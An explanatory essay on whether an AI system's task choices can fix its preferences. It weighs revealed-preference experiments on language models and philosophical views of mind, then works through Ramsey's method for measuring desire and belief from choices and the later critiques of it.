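# Can choices alone fix an AI system's preferences?

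## The question and the terms it uses

Someone who ranks tea above coffee has what economists and philosophers call a preference. For about a century, many of them have tried to infer preferences from choices instead of asking what goes on in people's heads. In 1926, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out how to derive numbers for a person's desires and degrees of belief from that person's choices. Language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that produce text in reply to text, raise the question of whether the same approach could settle what a machine prefers without any claim about what happens inside it.

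Suppose a researcher asks a language model to choose between alphabetizing forty words and writing some metaphors, and then to do the task it chose. She does this a hundred times, and the model picks the metaphors 95 times. What has she learned about its preferences?

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made offers of this kind to twenty models, which had to start work on whatever they picked. The typical gap between the most and least favoured types of question corresponded to a 97 per cent chance of picking the favourite. They define "preferences" thinly, as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of task, to avoid questions about consciousness.

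Even in the thin sense, "it prefers writing metaphors" could be a wrong description of the model's choices. If the metaphor task always came first, the model might choose it only because it favours option A. Wang and colleagues found large biases of this sort in several models, so they randomised the order and removed the estimated effect from their scores. *Social Priors* (2026), which borrows their design, runs every pair in both orders. The model might also be responding to a different feature of the task. The metaphor task is creative, but it may also be shorter or better worded, and Wang and colleagues concede that features correlated with their labels could be driving the choices they recorded.

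### How a language model produces a choice

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It receives the prompt (here, the text that describes the two tasks and asks for A or B) as a sequence of tokens and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. It then adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, as lecture slides from Stanford describe. In the simplest case, the "choice" is a single draw of the letter A or B.

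Before the draw, the software divides every logit by a number called the temperature, T, which the operator sets. The tutorial *Chapter 11 · Sampling* gives the general formula. Where only two letters are in play, with logits a and b, it reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T)).

If a model picks A 95 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, the gap between the logits of the two options is about 2.94. With the same model and prompt, the share rises to 99.7 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 81 per cent at a temperature of 2. Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the token with the highest score, the model picks A every time. The model favours A at all of these settings, but how often it picks A depends partly on the setting. Wang and colleagues ran all their models at a temperature of 1, while *Social Priors* reads the probabilities of the two letters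 directly. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the letter it picks also depends on that reasoning, which is generated anew in each run.

It is also unclear who is choosing. In Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its first training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user is in an important sense talking to that character and not to the AI itself. A prompt can call up a different character with different tastes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) warn that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona and not to the model. The 95 picks might therefore be evidence about the Assistant, about an underlying agent that some people think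 wears the Assistant as a mask, or only about this model under this prompt.

### Choice, preference, utility, credence, disposition

To choose is to take an option from a set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) describes choice formally, using a function that assigns to each non-empty set of options those the agent has not ruled out. More than one option may remain.

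A preference compares two options from an agent's point of view. If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, but not Y as high as X, it strictly prefers X. If it ranks each at least as high as the other, it is indifferent. An agent may also have no ranking of the two, which is different from ranking them equal. The simplest rule for inferring preference from choice counts X as at least as good as Y whenever the agent chooses X from some set that contains Y. In the opening case, the model chose the metaphors on some occasions and the sorting on others, so the rule, applied literally, gives the strange result that the model is indifferent. Researchers therefore fit a statistical model to the frequencies, which adds an assumption about where the five odd picks came from.

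Utility is a number that represents how much an agent desires an option. In the nineteenth century it usually meant an amount of pleasure, and economists used it to explain preferences. Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, instead started from preferences and constructed numbers to match them. Utilities in this newer sense have no natural zero or unit, much as the same temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

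The Boltzmann model, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is a common way to relate utilities to the choices of an imperfect agent. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to e^(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent takes the better option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, its probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Replacing β with 1/T, where T is the sampling temperature, and utilities with logits gives the formula for a language model's next-token probabilities. This shared formula doesn't show that the logits are the model's utilities. A logit is a score for a token, and when the letter A labels an option, its score can reflect the option's position and the prompt's wording as well as the task.

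Credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). It matters here because most choices depend on both belief and desire. Someone who takes an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. One such choice cannot separate belief from desire, but Ramsey's method separates them using many choices.

Finally, a disposition is what something would do in given circumstances, whether or not they arise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006), "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep. The hundred recorded picks are events, but the disposition behind them also covers offers nobody made, such as one written in sixty words instead of forty, or the same offer in French. Anyone who says that choices settle a preference should say whether "choices"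 means the record or the disposition, because the record is always a small sample.

### What it would be for choices to "fix" a preference

The word "fix" can mean at least three things here. Choices may be evidence for a preference. They may single out one preference, so that no other ranking fits the choices equally well. Or having the preference may just consist in making a certain pattern of choices, with no further fact to find.

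One can accept some of these claims and reject others. The height of the mercury in a good thermometer singles out the temperature of a room, but the temperature does not consist in that height. The American philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended the opposite combination. They held that having beliefs and desires consists in showing patterns of behaviour that an interpreter could make sense of. Both also accepted that several incompatible interpretations may do equally well, so behaviour can fail to single out one belief, and there may be no fact about which interpretation is correct.

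Economists have disagreed about the third claim since Paul Samuelson suggested in 1938 that they define preference by choice and drop the psychology. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) describes the two camps. Behaviourists treat preferences as constructs that re-describe what people do. Mentalists, whose side Dietrich and List take, treat them as real phenomena, comparable to electrons. Mentalists can infer a great deal about preferences from choices, as physicists learn about electrons from the tracks they leave, but they don't equate preferences with choices.

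For machines, even the first claim is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some mentalists distinguish agents that have preferences as states of mind (humans, perhaps higher animals) from things like machines, plants and institutions, which lack such states but may still behave as if they were choosing from a ranking. If that is right, the AI system has no preference, so the 95 picks can't be evidence of one.

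### What "internal state" can mean

The promise to make no claim about internal states is just as ambiguous. "Internal state" may mean a felt experience, such as pleasure in doing one task or boredom in doing the other. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the hedonic theory of desire. On this theory, to desire that something be true is just to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so a system that couldn't feel anything would have no desires.

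A preference may also be a causal state, meaning a condition of the system with particular causes and effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a program's font-size setting. Changing it changes the size of the letters on the screen, though presumably it feels like nothing to be that program, and one can describe what the setting does without asking what it is about.

A preference may instead be a representation, a state that carries content. Ice cream can be represented as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. Gilg and colleagues use this contrast to define an evaluative representation as one that represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context.

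A theory of preference can require neither feelings nor content and still require a causal state, which the offer of two tasks triggers and which leads to the answer "A". Someone who says "no claims about internal states" and means only feelings therefore gives up much less than someone who also means content and causal states.

### Four views and an alien

Behaviourism is the view that to have a mental state is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that few philosophers and cognitive scientists still hold this view, though Dietrich and List find it still influential in economics.

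Interpretationism is Dennett and Davidson's view that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. In Dennett's version, this requires that treating the system as a rational agent reveal patterns in its behaviour that someone who knew only its physics or its design would miss.

Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other states. What the state is made of does not matter, so a Martian with an anatomy unlike ours could be in pain if something in it played the same causal role that pain plays in us.

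Representationalists hold that to believe or desire something is to have an internal representation with that content, one that plays the right role in the system. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), which argues for a rival view, concedes that this is probably the dominant account of belief in recent academic philosophy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that separates them. An alien called Rudolfo arrives by spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. His behaviour, both actual and potential, is normal by human standards, but we know almost nothing about what is inside his head. The question is whether he believes that a field goal is worth three points. We can also ask whether he prefers tax law to criminal law.

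A behaviourist considers only what Rudolfo does and would do. An interpretationist will normally do the same. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that even an interpretationist would probably deny that Rudolfo has a mind if a hidden operator were steering his every move, because the explanation of each move would depend on the operator's thoughts about that move. A representationalist also needs to know what is inside Rudolfo. His success in court is good evidence that he represents the tax code somehow, but if surgeons opened him up and found nothing that carried such content, then on this view he would have no beliefs about tax, however many cases he won.

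The functionalist's answer depends on how much the role includes. If it includes little beyond dispositions to act and to move from one state to another, Rudolfo very likely fills it. Psychofunctionalists take the role from an empirical theory of human cognition, and they might say that Rudolfo is built too differently from humans to fill it. The same applies to a language model, so we can't predict how someone will interpret the 95 picks just from knowing that they are a functionalist.

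### Why moral status comes into it

According to desire satisfactionism, a widely held theory of welfare, a life goes well to the extent that the desires of the one who lives it are satisfied. If a system has desires, then on this theory things can go better or worse for it, which gives others a reason to take it into account. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue on this basis that some existing AI systems, namely programs that give a language model a memory and the ability to plan, have wellbeing whether or not they are conscious. Other philosophers hold that nothing can have wellbeing without consciousness. If they are right, a system's choices could not establish that it has wellbeing unless they also showed that it is conscious. Wang and colleagues take no position on whether the models they tested have experiences or moral status. Even if desire satisfactionism is true, choices may not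 show whether a system has the relevant kind of desire. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only genuine attraction counts towards welfare. A person with a compulsion, for example, may be disposed to pursue something without being genuinely attracted to it. If Heathwood is right, a researcher could be certain that a model is disposed to pick the metaphors and still not know whether it has the kind of desire that matters morally.

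## Ramsey's method for measuring desire and belief from choices

Wang and colleagues got their scores from how often language models picked each kind of task. Ramsey's method also turns choices into numbers, but without counting them. The experimenter offers options whose outcomes depend on something uncertain, such as a coin toss or whether it will rain tomorrow, and looks for pairs the agent is indifferent between. With enough of these pairs, she can work out how much the agent wants each outcome and how likely it thinks rain is.

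Ramsey described the method in *Truth and Probability*, an essay written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. He was arguing against the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that probability was a logical relation between propositions and that people could, at least in some cases, perceive it. Ramsey said he perceived no such relation, and he suspected that nobody else did either, since people agreed so little about which relation held between any two propositions. He accepted that physicists could treat probabilities as frequencies, but for everything else he wanted to treat them as degrees of belief. Suppes (2006) recounts in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* that Ramsey saw little use in telling people to believe something to degree two-thirds if nobody knew what sort of belief that was. He therefore needed a way to measure belief.

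### Feelings and bets

In one of Ramsey's examples, a traveller on an unfamiliar road must decide whether asking for directions is worth the trouble. If she walks on without asking, her choice is as ambiguous as taking an umbrella, because she may be nearly sure of the way, or quite unsure but not much bothered about getting lost.

Ramsey thought it was hopeless to measure belief by asking someone how sure she feels, because people often have hardly any feeling about the beliefs they hold most strongly, such as those they take for granted. Even if feelings of conviction existed and we could measure them, he thought they would give us the wrong quantity. The only unit he could see for a feeling was the smallest difference a person can notice. He saw no reason to think that someone passes through as many noticeable differences between degrees of belief of one-third and one-half as between two-thirds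 and five-sixths, although the two intervals are equal. A belief of degree one-third is clearly connected with action, though, because it would lead someone to bet at odds of 2 to 1.

Suppes thinks that Ramsey dismissed the measurement of feelings too quickly. In 1921 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had studied at Cambridge, published a theory for measuring sensations such as loudness that allowed for differences too small to notice. Ramsey never mentions it, but it could at most have given him a better scale for feelings. It would not have helped him measure strong beliefs that come with no feeling.

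The established way to measure belief was to offer people bets and find the lowest odds they would accept. Ramsey called this "fundamentally sound" but inexact and not general enough. Some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, the offer of a bet may itself change someone's opinion, and an extra pound usually means less to people the more pounds they already have. Suppose a man is indifferent between £25 for certain and a ticket that pays £100 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If we treat money as the measure of what he wants, his credence in rain is 0.25. But if he values money in proportion to the square root of the amount, £25 is worth 5 to him and £100 is worth 10, so his credence is 0.5. To learn his credence from the bet, we first need to know how much he wants the prizes.

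### The theory behind the method

Ramsey got round this by assuming a theory of how people act. According to the theory, a person's actions depend entirely on their desires and opinions, and they do whatever they think most likely to get them what they want. When they are uncertain, they weigh each outcome by their degree of belief that it will happen.

The theory applies to what Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, calls conditional prospects, which are options of the form "X if P is true, Y if it is not". Writing u for utility and c for credence, the assumption is that

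u(X if P, Y if not) = c(P) × u(X and P) + (1 − c(P)) × u(Y and not-P).

The formula uses "X and P" rather than just "X" because the truth of P can change how much someone wants X. Suppose a woman values the beach at 10 in sunshine and at 2 otherwise, and a film at 4 whatever the weather. We offer her a choice between "the beach if it's sunny, a film if not" and "a film if it's sunny, the beach if not". If her credence in sunshine is c, the first offer is worth 4 + 6c to her and the second 2 + 2c. She will prefer the first even if she is certain it will be cloudy, so we can't infer anything about her credence from her choice.

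Ramsey therefore began with propositions whose truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to how much the agent values anything else. He called them "ethically neutral", though ethics has nothing to do with it. By good and bad he meant only what a person desires or is averse to. If P is neutral, "X and P" is worth the same as X, and the formula becomes

u(X if P, Y if not) = c(P) × u(X) + (1 − c(P)) × u(Y).

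### The four steps

Suppose we want to measure the desires and beliefs of an AI assistant that can write a poem, fill in a spreadsheet, proofread a letter or translate a page. It prefers the poem to the spreadsheet.

The first step is to find a neutral proposition in which the assistant has a credence of exactly one half. A coin landing heads is the natural candidate. We offer the assistant "poem if heads, spreadsheet if tails" and "spreadsheet if heads, poem if tails". If it is indifferent between them, then, with X for the poem and Y for the spreadsheet,

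c × u(X) + (1 − c) × u(Y) = c × u(Y) + (1 − c) × u(X),

which rearranges to

(2c − 1) × (u(X) − u(Y)) = 0.

The assistant prefers the poem, so u(X) − u(Y) isn't zero. Then 2c − 1 must be zero, and c is one half. If the assistant had been indifferent between the two tasks, it would have been indifferent between the two offers whatever the value of c, so the test would not have revealed c. Ramsey also assumed that a proposition that passes this test with one pair of outcomes passes it with every pair. He said that one of his axioms guaranteed this, but Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, points out that no such axiom appears in Ramsey's list.

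The second step is to compare differences in value. A ranking of the four tasks wouldn't tell us whether the assistant prefers the poem to proofreading by more than it prefers translation to the spreadsheet. With the coin, we can find out. For any four outcomes α, β, γ and δ, Ramsey counted the gap from α to β as at least as large as the gap from γ to δ when the agent finds "α if P, δ if not" at least as good as "β if P, γ if not". As P has a credence of one half, this preference means that

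½u(α) + ½u(δ) ≥ ½u(β) + ½u(γ),

and this is the same as

u(α) − u(β) ≥ u(γ) − u(δ).

We offer the assistant a choice between "poem if heads, spreadsheet if tails" and "proofreading if heads, translation if tails". If it prefers the first offer, the gap between the poem and proofreading is larger than the gap between translation and the spreadsheet. Suppes and Donald Davidson, whose interpretationism was discussed earlier, used this idea in theoretical and experimental work in the 1950s.

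In the third step, we build a scale. We may choose any two outcomes that the assistant doesn't value equally and give them any two numbers, as long as the better one gets the higher number. Let the poem be 1 and the spreadsheet 0. Then we look for a task that the assistant finds exactly as good as a coin-flip between them. If that task is proofreading, then proofreading has a utility of 0.5. If translation is as good as a coin-flip between proofreading and the spreadsheet, it has a utility of 0.25. We can keep halving intervals as long as we can find suitable tasks. After ten rounds of halving every interval, the marks on the scale are 1/1024 apart.

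The same trick extends the scale beyond the two starting outcomes. If the poem is as good as a coin-flip between a fifth task and the spreadsheet, the fifth task's utility is 2. If the spreadsheet is as good as a coin-flip between another task and the poem, that task's utility is −1.

Only in the fourth step do we measure credences in general. Suppose the assistant finds Z exactly as good as "X if Q, Y if not", where it isn't indifferent between X and Y. Its credence in Q is then

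c(Q) = (u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y)).

This is the formula for conditional prospects, solved for the credence. If the assistant finds translation as good as "poem if it rains, spreadsheet if not", its credence in rain is (0.25 − 0) / (1 − 0), or 0.25.

Q need not be neutral here. But if rain affects how much the assistant wants to write a poem, X has to be the utility of writing a poem in the rain, and Y the utility of filling in a spreadsheet in dry weather. Ramsey covered this in a footnote requiring X to include the truth of the proposition and Y to include its falsity.

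We should also get the same credence whichever prizes we use. If the assistant's credence in rain is 0.25, then "proofreading if it rains, spreadsheet if not" should be worth 0.125, the same as a coin-flip between translation and the spreadsheet. If the assistant instead found the offer as good as translation itself, we would get a credence in rain of 0.5, and the method would have failed to find a single credence. Ramsey said that we must suppose the ratio to be the same for all the outcomes that fit, but he didn't prove that it is.

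### What the axioms require and what the theorem proves

Ramsey listed eight conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences, and claimed that utilities of this kind exist for any agent that meets them. A result of this form is called a representation theorem. Ramsey only sketched the proof, and said that filling in the details would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Bradley filled in much of what Ramsey left out.

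Some of the axioms require consistency. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and if it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it must find A at least as good as C. An agent that has no ranking of two tasks, rather than ranking them equal, fails the requirement to compare any two options. Similarly, if the difference in value from poem to proofreading is at least as large as a second difference, and the second is at least as large as a third, the first must be at least as large as the third. Any two neutral propositions with a credence of one half must also be interchangeable, so that it doesn't matter which fair coin we use.

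Other axioms require certain things to exist. There must be at least one neutral proposition with a credence of one half. For any two outcomes, there must be another halfway between them in value. For any three, there must be a fourth whose difference in value from one of them equals the difference between the other two. No outcome may be infinitely better than another. Ramsey also included an axiom of continuity, but he explained it so briefly that Elliott finds its purpose somewhat mysterious. Bradley's version omits it.

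The requirement of midpoints is very strong. There must be another outcome between the poem and proofreading, another between that outcome and the poem, and so on without end, so an agent that meets all of Ramsey's axioms must have preferences over infinitely many outcomes. A laboratory can only use a finite list of tasks, so the experimenter can only narrow some utilities and credences down to a range. In 1956 Davidson and Suppes published a version of the theory for finite sets of options, though it still relies on neutral propositions.

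If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem guarantees that we can assign a utility to every outcome so that one gap in utility is at least as large as another exactly when the agent's choices between coin-flips imply that it is. The assignment is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If u works, then so does any u′ with

u′ = a × u + b,

where a is greater than 0, and nothing else does. We could have called the poem 110 and the spreadsheet 10, and translation would have come out at 35. The credence in rain would still have been (35 − 10) / (110 − 10), or 0.25, because neither the zero nor the unit affects a ratio of differences. So credences, unlike utilities, don't depend on the scale we choose.

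According to Bradley, the key to the proof is a theory of measurement by the German mathematician Otto Hölder. Ramsey's axioms make differences in value behave enough like differences between numbers for Hölder's results to apply. Bradley thinks Ramsey would have known Hölder's work, but Suppes thinks it unlikely and finds Ramsey surprisingly ignorant of what people outside Cambridge had written about measurement.

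Ramsey also wanted to show that credences measured in this way obey the laws of probability. For example, someone's credence in rain and their credence in no rain should add up to 1. He used more complicated offers to define an agent's credence in one proposition given another, and argued that anyone whose credences broke the laws would have inconsistent preferences. His answer to Keynes was therefore that the laws of probability are rules for keeping one's degrees of belief consistent, and that nobody has to perceive a logical relation to follow them.

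Ramsey's argument also needed an assumption about possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. He assumed that, for any proposition and any level of value, the proposition is true in some world with that value and false in another world with the same value. Bradley says this contradicts the rest of Ramsey's system. He instead assumes that, for any two propositions, some further circumstance can be added to the first to make it exactly as good as the second. For instance, however good a holiday would be on average, in some circumstances it would be no better than a day at the office.

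### The assumption about expected utility

Every step above uses the formula for conditional prospects, so the method works only for an agent that maximises expected utility. Ramsey assumed that people roughly do. He admitted that psychologists had given up the theory of action behind this assumption, but he thought it was close enough to the truth for his purposes, especially in "our self-conscious or professional life". He compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which was still useful although people knew it was false. Elliott takes him to be speaking of considered judgements by people who are sober and not in distress, and finds the assumption quite plausible for them. Ramsey's essay gives no reason to think the assumption plausible or implausible for an AI assistant.

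Some departures from the assumption would show up in the assistant's choices. Suppose it is cautious and, in any coin-flip, gives a weight of 0.6 to the worse outcome and 0.4 to the better one. It would still be indifferent to swapping heads and tails, so the coin would pass the test in the first step. But when we found that proofreading was as good as a coin-flip between the poem and the spreadsheet, we would value it at 0.5, while the assistant values it at 0.4. We would value translation at 0.25, while the assistant values it at 0.16. If summarising were as good as a coin-flip between the poem and proofreading, we would value it at 0.75, while the assistant values it at 0.64. We would then expect the assistant to be indifferent between proofreading and a coin-flip between summarising and translation. But it values that coin-flip at only 0.352, so it would choose proofreading, and we would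 know that something was wrong.

However, if the assistant passes every test of this kind, this shows only that its choices fit the description of an agent that maximises expected utility. It may not actually choose by weighting utilities by credences, and other descriptions may fit the same choices.

Bradley thinks many readers have missed what Ramsey achieved because they confuse measuring beliefs and desires with justifying a theory of rational choice. The theorem is weak as a justification because hardly anyone would accept the axiom about comparing gaps as a rule of rationality unless they already accepted expected utility theory. Ramsey's argument that rational beliefs obey the laws of probability has the same weakness, since it also depends on expected utility. Bradley thinks the axioms do much better as conditions under which choices determine the numerical measures of belief and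 desire.

### Propositions that make no difference

A more serious difficulty is that there may be no ethically neutral propositions. Ramsey's definition relied on Ludwig Wittgenstein's view at the time that the world consists of simple facts, each of which could change while all the others stayed the same. Ramsey called a proposition describing such a fact ethically neutral if any two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally valuable to the agent. Few philosophers now believe in such simple facts, and without them it is hard to explain what it means for two worlds to differ in only one respect.

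Bradley starts from the observation that no proposition is neutral with respect to absolutely everything. If the assistant cares whether it writes a poem, then it cares whether the coin lands heads when the offer is "a poem if heads". So he asks only that P make no difference to the value of other propositions. On his definition, P is neutral if, for every proposition Q,

(P and Q) is as good as Q, and Q is as good as (not-P and Q).

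For example, a world with dogs in it is no better or worse if a certain coin lands heads.

Elliott argues that even this is too much to ask. Let Q be "either the coin lands heads and I get $100,000, or it lands tails and I get kicked in the shins". If Q is true, whether I end up rich or with sore shins depends on how the coin lands. We can construct a proposition like Q for any P that might be true or false, so no such P comes close to meeting Bradley's definition. This matters because Bradley had granted that perfect neutrality might not exist and relied on good approximations to it.

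Elliott considers restricting the definition to the outcomes that appear in the offers. This would exclude artificial propositions like the one about the coin and the shins. The assistant's coin would count as neutral if landing heads or tails made no difference to how much the assistant wanted to write poems or do the other tasks. That seems plausible for a coin, but Elliott says that Ramsey gives us no reason to think that every agent has such a proposition, and the method needs one.

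Bradley defends Ramsey by pointing out that his best-known successor, the statistician Leonard Savage, needed a stronger assumption. Savage's 1954 theory, which most decision theorists follow, assumes that the value of an outcome never depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. Hot chocolate is a counterexample, since it is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot afternoon. Savage had to assume this kind of independence for every outcome and every state, while Ramsey needed it only for a few propositions, such as those about coins.

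Elliott's own solution is to do without neutrality. In the first step, Ramsey used the same two outcomes in both offers and swapped them round. Elliott uses different outcomes that are equally good. Suppose a woman cares a great deal about the weather. She would enjoy a museum in the rain exactly as much as a picnic in the dry, and she would dislike waiting for a bus in the rain exactly as much as queueing at a bank in the dry. We offer her "the museum if it rains, the bank if not" and "the bus stop if it rains, the picnic if not". Let x be the value of the two pleasant outcomes, y the value of the two unpleasant ones, and c her credence in rain. If she is indifferent between the offers, then

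c × x + (1 − c) × y = c × y + (1 − c) × x,

and c must again be one half. Each outcome already includes the weather in which it happens, so it doesn't matter that she cares about rain.

This approach needs many equally valuable outcomes. For any two worlds, there must be a proposition with a credence of one half that is true in some world just as good as the first and false in some world just as good as the second. Elliott expects some readers to dispute this, but argues that it usually holds. For example, a world much like ours in which an unnoticed coin toss long ago and far away landed heads is normally just as good as the same world with the coin landing tails. He still needs infinitely many outcomes and must still assume that every pair of prizes gives the same credence.

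In return, he gets utilities that are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and a unique credence for each proposition. But the credences need not obey the laws of probability. An agent could meet all his conditions and be more confident that it will rain on Tuesday than that it will rain at some point in the week. Elliott counts this in favour of his theorem, since ordinary people's beliefs probably aren't coherent either, and a method that could find only coherent beliefs would misdescribe them. He shows how to restore some of the laws with extra conditions. For example, if the order in which we state the two halves of an offer makes no difference to the agent, its credences in P and in not-P add up to 1. But Ramsey would have lost something by adopting the simpler theorem, because it doesn't support his claim that the laws of probability are the logic of partial belief.

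### What Ramsey thought he was measuring

Philosophers still disagree about what the numbers were supposed to be. Ramsey wrote that a degree of belief, like an interval of time, "has no precise meaning unless we specify" how to measure it. This sounds like operationalism, the view that a quantity is whatever a given measuring procedure yields. Since Ramsey's procedure uses only choices, an operationalist reading makes him a kind of behaviourist, for whom having a credence of 0.25 in rain just is choosing in a certain way. Elliott thinks Ramsey clearly had operationalist sympathies. But he also thinks it is awkward to treat the procedure as the definition, because an agent for whom no proposition is neutral would fail Ramsey's first axiom and so would have no degrees of belief at all.

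Bradley denies that Ramsey was an operationalist. On his reading, Ramsey saw that nobody can devise a way to measure something without already having a fairly rich idea of what it is, and he did not reject introspection the way behaviourists do. When Ramsey argued that strong beliefs often come without feelings, he appealed to his own failure to notice any. He also said that when we judge how strongly we believe something, we are judging how we would act in hypothetical circumstances, which Bradley takes to be an introspective judgement too. Bradley thinks Ramsey relied on choices because he considered them better evidence than people's reports of how strongly they believe things. Bradley would even let the experimenter ask people what they would prefer. This is partly a reply to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who objected that persuading someone to take Ramsey's strange offers seriously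 would change the beliefs being measured.

Ramsey's view can also be read as functionalist. He called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it", which he described vaguely as the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. Elliott regards this as an early statement of something like functionalism, which philosophers later formulated using another of Ramsey's inventions, the Ramsey sentence. On this reading, the representation theorem specifies the causal role of a credence of 0.25, for example, namely what it leads an agent to choose when combined with each possible set of desires.

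Ramsey defended this approach by comparing belief to electricity. Nineteenth-century physicists had studied the effects of electric currents without being able to say what a current was. Suppes replies that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell made the same point about electricity but still wanted a theory of the whole mechanism between cause and effect. Suppes complains that Ramsey offered no such theory for belief, and didn't explain how beliefs form or how to tell a belief from something merely imagined.

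By 1929 Ramsey had his own doubts about his 1926 essay. He wrote in a short postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, that the essay's defect was that it treated partial belief as a psychological phenomenon for a psychologist to define and measure. He now thought this sort of psychology would be unacceptable in a developed science, and instead treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. This description of the essay is a little awkward for Bradley, because it implies that in 1926 Ramsey wanted to define partial belief as well as measure it. But the definition need not have been behaviourist. Ramsey treated beliefs as causes of action in 1926, and it is hard to see how a belief could cause a pattern of choices if it were nothing more than that pattern.

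So the functionalist reading seems to fit the 1926 essay best. On this reading, when Ramsey's method gives the assistant a credence of 0.25 in rain, the number describes something in the assistant that helps produce its choices. Anyone who uses the method this way can avoid claims about what the assistant feels but must still make some claims about its internal states.

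## What counts as a choice, and when a choice shows indifference

Ramsey's method requires pairs of offers between which the agent is indifferent. It therefore assumes that the agent's response to a strange offer counts as a choice, and that an experimenter can tell when the agent is indifferent despite only seeing it take one thing or the other. Critics have questioned both assumptions.

### Offers that nobody can honour

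Ramsey distrusted money bets partly because offering someone a bet may change their opinions. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in *The Logic of Decision* that Ramsey's own method has the same fault. Suppose an experimenter offers a woman "sun tomorrow if this coin lands heads, snow if it lands tails". To treat that as a real option, she has to believe that he can make the weather depend on the coin. She doesn't, so he must first persuade her, and that changes the beliefs he is trying to measure.

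Bradley considers the reply that the person choosing needn't believe in the offer and only has to choose as if it would come true. But she can only do that by working out what she would prefer if such offers were reliable. That takes introspection, and in that case, Bradley says, we may as well ask her what she prefers instead of watching her choose.

Bradley thinks we can measure beliefs and desires by asking the subject, as long as we ask the right question. In self-report, which Ramsey and the behaviourists both reject, the subject looks inward and tells the observer how strongly she believes or wants something. In observed choice, the observer presents options, records what the subject takes, varies the options until he can rank them all, and calculates utilities and credences from the ranking. Bradley suggests asking the subject which of various possibilities she would prefer to be true,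 then doing the same calculation on her answers. This avoids Jeffrey's objection, because she can say whether she would rather have sun-if-heads or snow-if-heads without thinking that anyone could arrange either. However, the subject must have language and be able to judge her own preferences. Observed choice, which Bradley calls "just as applicable to earthworms as to philosophers", requires neither.

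A researcher can use all three procedures on a language model. She can ask it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it is of rain. She can make it start work on whatever it picks, as Wang and colleagues did. Or she can ask which of two tasks it would rather do. But Bradley's distinction between choosing and answering depends on what happens in the subject as well as on what the experimenter asks. A model answers "Which would you prefer?" by sampling tokens, just as it does when it gives the letter that picks a task. The answer may come from something like a judgement about the model's own ranking, or the model may have learned what people usually say when asked this. We can't tell which from the wording of the question. Until there is independent evidence that a model's answers come from such a judgement, it seems safer to treat them as observed choices, like the earthworm's.

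A milder version of Jeffrey's problem affects observed choices too. A researcher really can toss a coin and assign a poem or a spreadsheet accordingly, but the model only has the prompt's word for it. Take the assistant from Ramsey's four steps, which values the poem at 1, proofreading at 0.5 and the spreadsheet at 0. Suppose it trusts offers of a definite task but thinks there is only an 80 per cent chance that anyone will honour a coin-flip, and expects the spreadsheet otherwise. A coin-flip between the poem and the spreadsheet is then worth

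0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4

to it, and the experimenter will give a utility of 0.5 to some task that the assistant values at 0.4. If the assistant doubted definite offers just as much, and expected the spreadsheet whenever they fell through, the doubt would cancel out. So the experimenter must assume that the assistant trusts both sorts of offer equally, which is an assumption about its beliefs.

### Is a preference anything more than a pattern of choices?

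Whether observed choice is enough also depends on what a preference is. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes three meanings of "revealed preference": a research programme, a claim about evidence, and a claim about what preferences are.

The programme began in 1938 with Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of "the last vestiges of utility analysis" because utility seemed impossible to measure. He tried to derive what economists knew about consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. For example, someone who buys one basket of goods when she could afford another should not buy the second when she could afford the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that further restrictions of this sort yield everything utility theory had told economists about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite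 record of choices, so the programme had, as Beck notes, produced tools for deriving the utility it set out to abolish.

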